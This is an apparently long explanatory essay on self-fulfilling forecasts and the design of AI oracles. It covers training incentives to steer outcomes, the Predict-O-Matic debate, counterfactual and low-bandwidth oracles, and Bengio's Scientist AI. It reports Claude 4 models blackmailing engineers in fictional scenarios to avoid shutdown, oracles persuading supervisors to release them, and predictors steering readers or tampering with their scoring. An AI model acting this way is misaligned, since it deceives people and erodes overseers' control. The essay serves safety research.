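A score can favour a false forecast without any system ever learning to make one. It depends on how developers use the score in training. Consider again the company whose true chance of failure becomes 0.15 + 0.25p once lenders have read the forecast p. The honest forecast, 0.2, has an average quadratic score of 0.68. The best-scoring forecast, 0.05, averages about 0.70. Suppose developers train a forecaster on a large number of such companies, in one of four common ways:

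| Training method | Does it reward influence? | Forecast it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the model once to past records | No | 0.2, if nobody published forecasts at the time |
| Retrain on outcomes that followed earlier forecasts, treating each outcome as given | No | 0.2 |
| Try out forecasts and reinforce the ones that scored well | Yes | 0.05 |
| Train several models and keep the one that scored best in use | Yes | whichever is closest to 0.05 |

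A model trained on past records can improve its score only by predicting them more accurately, because its predictions can't change them. It may still be wrong after release if people react to its forecasts, as drivers did to the forecast of a 90% chance of a jam.

### Treating the outcome as given

Retraining is less obviously safe, because the new outcomes depend partly on the old forecasts. What matters is how the training method uses them. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, changes the model in small steps, each in the direction that would have improved its score on the outcomes that occurred. For the quadratic score, the average step is proportional to

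f(p) − p

so it moves the forecast towards the truth and stops only at a fixed point. A method that also counted the forecast's effect on the outcome would instead follow

f(p) − p + f′(p)(p − 0.5)

where f′(p) is the slope of the response function. At the honest forecast of 0.2, the first part is zero and the second is 0.25 × (−0.3) = −0.075. This method would therefore keep lowering the forecast until it reached 0.05.

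Oesterheld and colleagues prove that repeated steps of the first kind converge to a fixed point if training starts close enough to it and people react weakly enough. Small steps can help training converge even when people react strongly. For example, the forecast for the city that alternated between hosepipe bans and shortages would settle at 0.5 if it moved only a tenth of the way towards the latest true chance each month and officials' response had no jump. When there are several fixed points, the starting point, not the score, determines which one training reaches, as it did for the two newspapers.

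The same holds for "no-regret" learning, which compares the forecaster with an imaginary expert who knows the true chance in each case but cannot influence the outcomes. Regret is the amount by which the expert outscores the forecaster. In the lenders example, a forecaster who always publishes 0.05 has an average regret of 0.025 per company. An honest forecaster has no regret, even though its score is lower. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under fairly mild conditions, average regret shrinks to zero if and only if average error does. The forecasts may still move from one fixed point to another. But if the expert could also change the outcomes by publishing its own forecasts, a forecaster would have to steer as well as the expert to avoid regret.

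A market can also keep its traders honest if each of them is small. In Oesterheld and colleagues' model, the market's forecast is an average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by how much money each trader has. For the quadratic score and a yes-or-no event, a trader with a share w of the money gains nothing by misreporting by more than

w × slope of f × |p − 0.5|

where p is that trader's forecast. With a slope of 0.25, a trader with 1% of the money would misreport by at most about an eighth of a percentage point. If one trader has most of the money, however, the market's forecast can be wrong even though the small traders' forecasts are nearly right.

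### Rewarding whatever scored well

Reinforcement learning tries different forecasts and makes the ones that scored well more likely. It doesn't require a model of how forecasts affect lenders. If 0.05 scores better than 0.2 on average, the system will learn to publish 0.05, whether the higher score came from accuracy or from influence. Oesterheld and colleagues note that this applies both to policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probability of each forecast directly, and to Q-learning, which estimates each forecast's average score and picks the forecast with the highest estimate.

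This may take a lot of data, because steering here gains only 0.0225 points per company and luck affects individual scores far more. A developer would have to try each forecast on about 5,300 companies before the difference in average scores reached two standard errors.

Selecting among finished models creates the same incentive, as it did for the newspaper choosing between bank-run models. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of an automatic search for the best training settings. If the search ranks settings by the total score each resulting model earned in use, it will favour settings that produce steering. A buyer who compares vendors can unintentionally favour steering in the same way. Suppose one vendor's model publishes 0.2 and another's publishes 0.05, each for lenders in a different region. After each has made forecasts for 100 companies, the steering model would be ahead about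 61% of the time. This pressure is weak, but it accumulates if buyers repeat the comparison every year.

If both models instead forecast the same companies and the lenders average the two forecasts, the true chance of failure is about 0.18, and the honest model outscores the other by 0.034 points. Steering raises the rival's score too, as in Hudson's zero-sum competition. Buyers can therefore reduce the incentive to steer by comparing forecasters on the same events, although two vendors who both steer could still look equally good.

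### Experiments on hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether selection could teach a system to steer when its ordinary training did not. They called an incentive "hidden" if it was present but the learning method did not respond to it.

In the first test, a system repeatedly predicted two random numbers that averaged zero, so the best forecast for each was 0. But if it forecast more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number became perfectly predictable on the next round. This added at least 0.25 to the current forecast's average squared error but made a later error smaller.

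Systems trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never made the false forecast. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of the resulting systems learned to make the false forecast. This happened more often with larger populations and more frequent selection.

In the second test, each learner played a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered the immediate reward by half a point but raised the next round's reward by one point. The learners' objective included only the immediate reward, so they should never have cooperated. Ordinary training again gave the intended result, but population-based training often produced cooperation.

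Selection had this effect even when it was based on a single round. A learner that cooperates in one round probably cooperated in the round before, so its current reward tends to be high. Q-learning could also keep cooperating without any selection among learners, and in three of five runs it did so 80 to 90% of the time, because its estimates mostly compared cooperation that followed cooperation with defection that followed defection. An objective that counts only immediate reward therefore doesn't always produce a system that acts only on immediate reward.

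Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's move went to the next learner. This worked well in the two simple tests, although cooperation still reached 20% in one case with ten learners. It worked poorly in a simulated news service, where showing users an article made them more interested in its topic and users who disliked what they saw tended to leave.

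Krueger and colleagues built the news service so that its audience would change under either kind of training. Systems given population-based training predicted clicks better than those given ordinary training, but they also changed users' interests more and drove away some types of user faster. These extra changes appeared only in systems with an accuracy above 60%. Below that, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training.

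These experiments are good evidence that selection can change what a system learns, because the score stayed the same and only the training method differed. But they used tiny systems in environments designed to make steering possible. Hudson's later experiments with a simulated user support the same general point in another small environment. Neither set of experiments shows how much commercial forecasters gain from influence.

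### The Predict-O-Matic debate

A system might also make self-fulfilling forecasts without any reward for influence. The best-known discussion of this began with Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, published in October 2019, about a machine that predicts anything people ask about. An engineer in the story argues that the machine's answer is the same as the event it expects, so the machine would consider the event certain given its own prediction.

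John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that the machine can't take its own prediction into account, because it hasn't made the prediction yet. A stock analyst who thinks a share is overpriced may realise that saying so will lower the price, and look for a forecast that will still be true once published. Maxwell expected an ordinary machine-learning system to leave out this extra step. Such a system might have data about itself, but it would treat that data like any other. Maxwell offered a prize for a clear explanation of how this could go wrong.

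Evan Hubinger answered that training tends to favour simple models. A system that predicts a world containing itself would need its method of prediction twice, once to make predictions and once to describe itself, and using the same machinery for both would be simpler. Maxwell objected that the training data usually contain nothing about the system, so there would be no second copy to remove. The answer depends on the data. A model doesn't need to represent itself to predict old rainfall records, but recent news includes a lot about AI forecasters.

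Lukas Finnveden pointed out that Maxwell was imagining training on a fixed set of data, while he was imagining a machine that makes a prediction, sees what happens and learns from the result. Finnveden expected such a machine to learn to find fixed points. Whether it does depends on how it learns, since trial and error usually leads to a false forecast instead.

Vanessa Kosoy gave an example of how a machine could end up at a fixed point without any model of its own influence. The machine predicts one of two outcomes, A or B, choosing each with the probability it assigns to that outcome. When it predicts A, A happens 99% of the time, and when it predicts B, B always happens. If it predicts B half the time, B happens 50.5% of the time. The machine learns from this, predicts B slightly more often, and eventually predicts only B. This happens because predicting B is slightly more self-fulfilling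 than predicting A, even though no score rewards the machine for making self-fulfilling predictions.

Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, described how a search inside a machine with no model of itself could produce the same result. Suppose machine A has data showing that machine B is always right. To predict the future, A drafts a story of what will happen and revises it until it is plausible. If an important person is about to consult B, any story in which B's forecast turns out wrong is implausible. A therefore revises B's forecast to fit the events, then the events to fit people's reaction to the forecast, until the two agree. If A and B are similar machines, A has found a self-fulfilling forecast.

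Maxwell acknowledged that this search might not always succeed, since making one part of the story more plausible could make another part less so. Even so, removing a machine's knowledge of itself isn't enough to prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. The machine would prefer a particular self-fulfilling forecast only if something in it favoured one correct forecast over another, such as a score that rewards predictability or a goal it already has.

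### Can a model trained only on the past still steer?

Training on past records doesn't reward steering, but it also doesn't fully determine what a model will do after release. Hudson and Treutlein point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that such records contain no cases in which the model's own forecast affected the outcome. Models that behave very differently when their forecasts do affect outcomes could therefore fit the records equally well.

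Three models for predicting bank runs could work in different ways. The first predicts what would happen if it published nothing. The second looks for a forecast that will be correct after publication. The third publishes whatever forecast will get the best score. All three give the same answers on old records, where their forecasts have no effect. Once depositors read the forecasts, the third might announce that a run is certain, because that forecast scored best in the newspaper example.

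People who worry about this argue that a capable model could work out that its forecasts matter without ever having seen an example. If it had learned to pursue a high score, it would have a reason to use its influence. Kosoy raised the related possibility that one of the hypotheses inside the predictor describes an agent with its own goals. That agent could predict correctly for a long time to gain influence over the machine's answers, then make a false prediction for its effect on the world. Oesterheld and colleagues also caution that a trained model may pursue a different objective in new situations, even if its training rewarded the right behaviour.

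The case against training producing the third model is that gradient descent never rewards it over the first, because the two give the same answers on the training data. The third model also has to represent its own score, predict people's reactions and search for a forecast that improves its score, and none of this extra work would help it during training. Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous patterns of error are rare among the predictors training could produce, which supports this view.

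The lack of pressure towards steering is a real advantage over reinforcement or selection in use. But there is no pressure against it either, so a lot depends on which of the equally accurate models training tends to find. Hudson and Treutlein consider it plausible that many predictors would treat each forecast separately, without trying to make later ones easier. They are less hopeful that a predictor would ignore all the effects of its forecasts by default, and they know of no reliable way to train it to do so. (Training only on forecasts that nobody has read is one proposal.)

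The dispute is harder to settle because a fixed data set can contain goals. Language models, for instance, learn from text that describes many characters with goals, including AI systems.

### Forecasts about AI that become training data

Alexander Turner (2025), in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, warned that text predicting misaligned AI could help to create it. A language model learns to continue text in likely ways. If most of the AI systems in its training text deceive people or resist being switched off, it may do the same when a prompt tells it that it is an AI. The predictions would then help to bring about what they describe, because the model was trained on them. However, Turner, a researcher at DeepMind, said in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical".

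In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, they added artificial documents, making up about 1% of the training text, about AI systems that behaved badly for one model and well for the other. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with a choice between two actions. In one scenario, inspired by the forecast *AI 2027*, the model had to choose whether to make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or to the model's own.

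The table gives the share of bad choices before any further training to make the models safe or helpful. The added documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions, but not those in the second.

| Training text | Questions covered by the added documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
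| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding bad examples had a small effect that didn't carry over to the other questions. The filtered model is better evidence that ordinary text about AI matters, since it made bad choices less often on both sets of questions. But the filter removed fiction, research and general discussion along with forecasts, so we can't tell which of these caused the difference. Adding good examples had by far the largest effect.

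Safety training reduced the differences but did not remove them. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model first trained on ordinary text still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model first trained with good examples. Oddly, the model first trained with extra bad examples behaved better after safety training than the one first trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier to train away. They couldn't afford to repeat the training runs to measure how much results vary by chance. A choice between two written answers is also a limited test of what a system would do.

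AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has an obvious interest in this question. Its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* accepts that the effect can occur, but argues that it usually requires very prominent examples and little later training against the behaviour. It cites an experiment in which models picked up a tendency to cheat on their tasks from documents about cheating. Every kind of later training that addressed the models' behaviour sharply reduced this tendency.

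Research at Anthropic suggests that gaps in the later training matter most. The company's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that safety training had mostly covered conversations, and that models acting on their own fell back on what they had learned about AI from text earlier in training. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

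Training on stories about well-behaved AI and documents about Claude's intended character reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues think the original expectations probably came from science fiction, but they didn't remove it to test this. Their results show that text about AI can change a model's behaviour, but are weaker evidence that pessimistic forecasts caused the blackmail.

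Keeping such forecasts out of public view would also have a drawback, because warnings can prompt developers to fix the problem. Developers can limit the effect on training without silencing anyone. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding good examples while leaving the pessimistic text in place worked much better than filtering out discussion of AI.

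## Can an oracle AI be designed to ignore the effect of its answers?

Better training text may improve a model's habits, but if developers score the model on what happens after people read its answers, it can still score higher by influencing those people. Developers can remove this incentive by scoring the model only on answers that nobody has read. The idea comes from research on oracles, AI systems that only answer questions.

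Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined oracles because a superintelligent system with flawed goals could do enormous damage, and giving it the right goals had proved harder than expected. An oracle looked safer than a system that acts because it could do harm only through an answer that someone read. They concluded that an oracle might well be safer but could still be dangerous. It might trick or bribe its users into giving it more control, or give answers whose side effects eventually led to its release. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, mention informal role-playing experiments in which the person playing the oracle persuaded the supervisor to let it out surprisingly often.

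### Scoring only the hidden answers

As a worst case, Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and gives whichever answer earns the most reward. They also assume that at least one possible answer would get it released and earn it the maximum reward, so an ordinary oracle would give that answer. Developers could prevent this by always switching the oracle off before anyone read its answer, but if that also ended its chance of a reward, it would have no incentive to answer well.

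Their *counterfactual oracle* works as follows:

1. A user asks about some measurable quantity F, such as a company's profit next year, and the oracle gives an answer o.
2. A random event E, called an *erasure*, then happens with a small probability. The oracle can neither foresee nor influence it.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
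4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the true value of F and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule S.

The reward is therefore

R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there isn't. The oracle earns the most by answering E(F | E), the average value of F to be expected when nobody reads the answer. In those cases the answer can't affect F, so the assumption behind proper scoring rules holds again and honesty pays best. It doesn't matter that erasures are rare. A 1% chance of erasure divides the expected reward for every possible answer by 100, which leaves the best answer the same.

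Everitt and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, explain this with a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. For an ordinary oracle, one path runs from the answer to the reader, to the outcome, and to the reward. A counterfactual oracle's reward depends instead on the outcome in a copy of the world where nobody reads the answer. The answer still affects the real world, but the real outcome no longer affects the reward, so the oracle has nothing to gain from steering that outcome.

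### A forecast of next month's infections

Suppose a health department asks a counterfactual oracle each month how many people will catch a disease the next month, and each answer has a 1-in-100 chance of staying hidden. If nobody sees a forecast, 100,000 people catch the disease. If the department publishes a forecast of x, people become more careful and the number falls to 100,000 − 0.25x.

| | Months in every 100 | Oracle's answer | Actual infections | Scored? |
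|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer published | 99 | 100,000 | 75,000 | no |
| Answer hidden | 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | yes |

The oracle's answer is a correct projection of what would happen if nobody read it. Anyone who mistakes it for a forecast will think the oracle is wrong by 25,000 almost every month. The correct forecast is 80,000, because publishing that number brings infections down to 80,000. But the oracle has no incentive to give that answer, which would be 20,000 too low in a hidden month. It also has no incentive to announce 300,000 and frighten everyone into staying at home, because it gets no reward in the months when people read its answer.

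Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a prediction was public, the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company that would have made 6 without a prediction therefore made 7.8 after the network predicted 6. A network retrained on the published cases would have predicted 7.8, then 8.88, and eventually 10.5, the fixed point. The network's error fell to zero only in the hidden cases. In the published cases, the formula suggests that the average squared error should level off at about 19, which corresponds to a typical error of 4.4 units of profit.

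### The same idea as ordinary machine learning

The design doesn't need a reward. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked whether a system that only predicts the next item in a sequence would work, and Armstrong (2019) showed in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that it would. The predictor's input is a history of observations and its own past predictions. Whenever its next prediction will stay hidden, a special message, e, appears at the end of the history. The predictor is designed to give the best prediction of the next observation as if e had just appeared, even when it hasn't. If no information leaks out, the next observation after an e has the same probability whatever the prediction was.

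This version also lets users measure a prediction's influence by asking for it with and without assuming e. In the infection example, the answer would be 100,000 if the predictor assumed e and 80,000 if it looked for a self-confirming answer, so publication matters a lot. For tomorrow's rain, the two answers would be the same.

Wei Dai (2019) explained the design in more familiar terms in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. An erasure means that developers have picked this question as a training example. They hide the system's answer until they have recorded the true outcome, then compare the two and adjust the system. Training never stops, so the system can adapt as the world changes.

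The random choice comes after the system has answered, so the system can't behave differently on the questions that will count. Christiano had already argued that a system that does well on the training questions must also do well on the rest, because nothing distinguishes them. Training on old records doesn't guarantee this, because nobody was reading the system's answers when those records were made.

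"Doing well" here still means answering as if nobody will read the answer, and it assumes that the scoring is secure. In the discussion under Wei Dai's post, Alex Turner objected that the score comes from a physical machine, which a capable oracle might tamper with. A simple comparison between a stored answer and an independently recorded outcome is hard to tamper with, and gradient descent wouldn't reward a model for trying. But a model that tries to be accurate and a model that tries to get a good score give identical answers until one has a chance to tamper. The design removes the incentive to steer outcomes, but this doesn't prove that the trained model has no disposition to steer them.

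### Answers from a short list

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, the oracle has to choose its answer from a short list that its users have checked in advance. In the extreme case, the list is just "yes" and "no". The oracle can't make a persuasive argument for letting it out, because no such argument is on the list.

Users read every answer, and the oracle's reward depends on what happens afterwards. For example, it might predict which of 1,000 companies will see its shares rise the most next week. The reward is then 1 if the chosen company ranks first, 0 if it ranks last, and in between for other ranks.

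The oracle's goal must concern only the current question. Otherwise it could spread a dangerous message over many harmless-looking answers. Two oracles could also split such a message between them. Suppose users are confident that any five-bit message, one of 32 possible answers, is safe. If they asked two oracles for half of a ten-bit answer each, the halves could combine in 1,024 ways, which nobody has checked. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider splitting an answer like this safe only if users can verify and reward the first half before they ask for the second.

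Limiting an oracle to a short list of answers does not prevent self-fulfilling ones. Suppose the newspaper's oracle in the earlier bank-run example can print only "run" or "no run", which readers treat as forecasts of 100% and 0%. By the response function used earlier, the chance of a run is 94.6% after "run" and 8.1% after "no run", so "run" is right 94.6% of the time and "no run" 91.9%. An oracle rewarded for being right would therefore print "run" and nearly always bring down the bank.

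### Which questions suit each design

Low-bandwidth oracles are therefore suitable for questions where giving an answer doesn't change which answer is best. Armstrong and O'Rourke call such questions *top answer preserving*. For example, if one company's shares are going to rise far more than any other's, they will still rise the most after investors hear the oracle's answer. These oracles are least suitable for questions where an unlikely answer becomes likely just because the oracle gives it.

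A counterfactual oracle can give answers of any length, but its users have to decide in advance what they will do if the answer stays hidden. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if they would test the treatment without seeing the answer, because otherwise the automatic system would have no result to compare the answer with.

In a 2019 post called *Contest*, Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle AI. The post's example is choosing which of many AI safety projects to fund. With a low-bandwidth oracle, the funder supports the project the oracle picks and a random one, and rewards the oracle if its pick does better after a year. (One entrant proposed a similar scheme for choosing experiments, but pointed out that the people running them might be influenced by which one they thought the oracle had picked. The entrant suggested hiding the oracle's ranking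 until independent experts had judged the results.) With a counterfactual oracle, the funder commits to supporting two random projects whenever the answer is hidden, and asks which project would most consistently beat the others.

According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best questions for the counterfactual oracle asked what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. Wei Dai, for instance, suggested asking for the best posts that would appear on a research forum over some future period. If the answer is hidden, the researchers write their posts as usual and the automatic system measures how similar the answer was to them. The main weakness of the design is that some answers, such as a forecast of infections, go out of date when people read them. Questions like Wei Dai's avoid this because the answers are things like proofs, which remain valid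 after people read them.

It does depend on who writes the posts. Another entrant worried that if a hostile AI arose in the world where the answer stayed hidden, it could write some of the posts, and the oracle would pass them on to its readers in the present. If people used oracles continually, such messages could travel back in stages from decades ahead. Users could prevent this relay by not consulting any oracle for a month after a one-month forecast is erased, but a hostile AI could still arise within that month.

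### An answer about the wrong world

The most serious complaint about counterfactual oracles is that they are least informative when a forecast matters most. Heitzig (2026) argues in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that someone who has read the answer is not in a world where nobody read it, and knew when asking that this would be so. The answer therefore "describes the wrong world" if the outcome depends on what readers believe.

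How much this matters depends on what the user is deciding. A health department deciding whether to warn the public needs to know what will happen without a warning, so 100,000 is the right number. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, observes that people who ask an oracle about future risks hope its predictions will be self-defeating.

A hospital manager ordering beds needs the actual number of infections, which is 75,000. The manager can work this out from past months, in which infections were 25% lower than the published answer, and the estimate will be correct as long as it stays private. If the department published 75,000 instead of 100,000, people would be a little less careful and 81,250 would catch the disease. So users can recover a forecast from the oracle's answer only if they know how people respond, and if they want to publish a correct forecast, they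 have to find the fixed point themselves.

Heitzig would rather have the oracle predict the world in which people read its answer. In Heitzig's view, people consult an oracle for its influence, and the danger comes from letting it choose among several self-consistent answers. Heitzig proposes reporting the smallest range that remains correct however readers narrow it down. Under fairly mild conditions, this range runs from the chance of the event with no forecast to the fixed point that repeated correction would reach from there. If the chance of a bank run were 20% without a forecast, the newspaper would print "10 to 20%", and if it were 65%, "65 to 90%". The oracle has no choice to make, but the second bank's depositors may still panic when they read the answer. The second bank's range also omits 10%, which would have been an equally correct forecast. Heitzig offers a variant that includes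 every self-consistent answer, but its range is wider.

### When several oracles publish

A counterfactual oracle learns from cases in which nobody saw *its* answer, but people may have seen an answer from another source. Hudson and Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle makes its prediction as if that prediction were hidden and the other oracle's were public, so each predicts how the world will react to the other's prediction.

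Suppose that two health departments do this for the same epidemic, with separate random erasures, and that people respond to the average of whatever forecasts they can see. When one answer is hidden, the other is nearly always public, so each oracle learns to answer 100,000 minus a quarter of the other's answer. Both settle at about 80,000, which is harmless and even convenient, because 80,000 is the correct public forecast. But if two newspapers did the same for the bank and both oracles started at 65%, their forecasts would drift up to 90%, just as a single newspaper's did when it corrected its own forecasts. Together the oracles would help to cause a run, even though neither would gain anything by steering.

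The obvious remedy is for all the oracles to share one random event, so that their answers on a topic disappear together. This is easy within one organisation, but much harder between competitors because they would have to agree on which questions count as the same. Hudson and Treutlein consider a more thorough fix, in which the oracle describes a world where no oracles can exist. They note that nobody knows how to train for this, because such a world never occurs, and that the oracle's answers might be of little use in a world full of AI systems.

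People can also cause the same problem with a single oracle. If its answer to an important question is hidden, they will be tempted to rephrase the question and ask again. For this reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid asking a second oracle after an erasure. If the health department broke the rule in half of the hidden months, the oracle's answers would have about half their usual influence in the months that count towards its score, and the incentive to steer would return.

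### Waiting for a hidden month

If the oracle answers one question a month and each answer has a 1-in-100 chance of erasure, it gets a score about once every eight years. Hudson and Treutlein note that this training can be slow and expensive, and that it throws away what developers could have learned from the published cases.

Hiding answers more often speeds up the training but makes the oracle less useful, and the loss is greater when its forecasts do more good. In the infection example, a month with a hidden answer has 25,000 more infections than a month with a published one. Hiding one answer in 100 therefore adds an average of 250 infections a month. Hiding one in ten would provide a score about every ten months but add an average of 2,500 infections a month.

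Developers can reduce the delay by asking many questions at once and rewarding the oracle with the sum of its scores, so that a single erasure produces hundreds of training examples. However, the oracle would learn less from 400 local infection counts from the same month than from 400 separate months. Developers could also reduce the delay by training the oracle on old records first and using the hidden cases only to correct it.

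Holtman's design hides answers only in the imaginary world that the system uses for planning, so people can read every real answer. This removes the delay and the extra infections, but the system must then use its model of the world to predict what would happen if nobody read the answer. If that model is wrong about how people behave without a forecast, there are no hidden months to reveal the mistake.

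### When the oracle is unsure

A contest entrant called sandfort raised a subtler problem. Even when the oracle's answer is hidden, people may form self-confirming beliefs for other reasons, and an uncertain oracle may do best by giving answers that match those beliefs.

Suppose a user asks for the exact wording of tomorrow's main headline. On an ordinary day there are thousands of possible headlines, none with more than a 0.1% chance. But there is a 1% chance that a self-reinforcing rumour about a bank will start overnight, in which case the headline will almost certainly be "Bank on the brink". That is the most likely headline, so the oracle gives it, even though it will be wrong 99 times in 100. If the user reads the answer and passes it on, it could start the rumour.

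The problem arises because the user asked for a single best guess. An oracle asked for the *probability* of a run would give the rumour its true weight of 1%. In a correction, sandfort also limited the claim to cases where the oracle is mainly uncertain about things its prediction could affect, and where self-confirming beliefs make the outcome easier to guess.

For the remaining cases, sandfort proposed using another counterfactual oracle, with the same erasures, to predict the first one's score. If the predicted score is far below the maximum, the user discards the answer unread. In the headline example, the chance of a correct answer is only 1%, so the user would never see the answer. But this filter would also remove many of the long, original answers that counterfactual oracles are best suited to produce, since even a very good oracle can rarely predict with confidence what a researcher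 will write next year.

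## Can a predictor foresee its own effects without being trained to prefer any?

A counterfactual oracle has no incentive to steer its readers because it describes a world in which nobody reads its answer. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants a predictor that accounts for people reading its answers but still gains nothing from how they react. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build such a predictor, called Scientist AI.

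Bengio and colleagues divide the design into three parts: data that separates facts from things people have merely claimed, a predictor trained on that data to return probabilities, and ordinary code around the predictor, called the *scaffold*, which determines what to release. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the predictor receives the input "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns 0.05.

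### Facts and claims

In Scientist AI's training data, only direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven statements would appear as plain facts. Everything else would be a *communication act*, labelled with its author, source and date, so that the predictor doesn't learn to imitate the people who wrote its data. For example, instead of "the bank is insolvent", the data would contain something like "the Daily Courier reported on 3 March that the bank is insolvent", which is true even if the bank is sound.

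The predictor then has to estimate whether the bank really is insolvent. Suppose one in ten such banks is insolvent, and the Courier would report insolvency for 60% of the insolvent banks and 5% of the solvent ones. After the report, the probability of insolvency is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.045), or about 57%. If the Courier prints every rumour it hears, so that the report is equally likely whether or not the bank is insolvent, the probability stays at 10%. A hundred websites that copied the story add almost no further evidence.

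Statisticians call the result of such a calculation the *Bayesian posterior*. For a statement y in a context x, it is

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

where P_0 is the prior, meaning the probabilities assumed before seeing any data, and D_n is a fixed set of n records. Nobody can calculate this exactly for every statement in English, so developers would train a neural network, Q, to approximate it. Whatever people later do with Q's answers, the target stays where it was.

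A second component, the *Explainer*, suggests possible reasons for each record, and Q estimates how probable they are. When a source claims that the bank is insolvent, the Explainer must include "the bank is insolvent" among the reasons. Data outside science consist almost entirely of claims, so without this rule the predictor would get little practice at judging facts there.

The predictor might not learn the intended meaning of a statement. It might instead treat "the bank is insolvent" as something closer to "a respectable source would say that the bank is insolvent". Bengio and colleagues argue that the real fact explains more of the data, and more simply, because it explains the newspaper reports, the bank's accounts and the later bankruptcy together. That is plausible for banks, but less so for subjects where measurements rarely settle a question. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive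 Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) named a drift in meaning when asked which part of the plan might be hardest, and could not completely rule it out.

### What consequence-invariance forbids

The central rule, *consequence-invariance*, is that no part of training may reward, penalise or rank a predictor because of what happens when people receive its answers. The rule applies to the score, the way training adjusts the network, and the choice among saved versions. It also covers consequences that somebody only predicts or hopes for.

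| Practice | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Reward forecasts that prove accurate after release | No |
| Keep the saved version that makes the fewest errors in use | No |
| Reward an answer because it should make later answers more accurate | No |
| Keep the saved version that best fits the fixed data | Yes |
| Train the predictor to say what would follow from releasing a forecast | Yes |
| Add later outcomes to the data for a new training run | Yes |

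The third practice is easy to overlook because it involves no contact with the outside world. In Bengio's example, a predictor models how a slanted answer would affect its own engineers. If the answer persuaded them to provide more computing power, the predictor's future errors would fall, so the slanted answer would score better if the score counted expected future errors.

The last practice resembles the ordinary retraining that raised one newspaper's forecast of a bank run to 90%. Scientist AI should do better, because its records would include the published forecasts, and it could learn from them how readers react. But the rule applies within a training run. If a company trained a new predictor every year and kept selling only those that did well in use, it would bring back the selection pressure even if every run followed the rule.

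Bengio and colleagues also state the rule mathematically. Roughly, if two possible futures are indistinguishable under the prior, swapping them should not change how training proceeds. They illustrate this with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The chance of moving up equals the released forecast, as long as that forecast is between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in that range is correct.

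A predictor could use this to steer the number. Suppose it forecast a 75% chance of an increase whenever the number was below 10, and a 25% chance whenever it was above. The number would end up hovering around 10, and every forecast would have been perfectly accurate.

But the prior is symmetric between up and down. A consequence-invariant predictor that forecasts 75% at +5 must therefore forecast 25% at −5, the mirror image. Steering towards 10 requires 75% at both places, so such a predictor can't do it. It could still steer the number towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection is limited by the available symmetries, and Bengio and colleagues have not worked out how many there are in realistic cases.

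They prove that the Bayesian posterior passes this test. A half-trained predictor almost certainly won't, because its errors will be lopsided, so they require only that the training process treat mirror-image predictors alike. They concede that this condition is hard to verify from a system's behaviour, and that more work is needed on exactly how the mathematical rule relates to the plain one.

### Asking what a forecast would do

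The predictor can still foresee its own effects, but to do so correctly it has to distinguish observing a forecast from choosing one. In old records, when newspapers printed a 90% chance of a bank run, it was usually because the bank's accounts were bad. If the predictor treated its own possible forecast of 90% as the same kind of evidence, merely considering that number would make the accounts look worse to it.

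Scientist AI would instead treat the release of a forecast as an *intervention*, written do(release q), which sets the number to q regardless of the state of the accounts. The intervention can change the predictor's estimate of what depositors will do next, but not its estimate of anything that has already happened.

The scaffold can then ask how likely a run would be if the newspaper released 10%, or 20%, and so on. The answers trace out the response function, as far as the predictor can estimate it. A forecast q is consistent if

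q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

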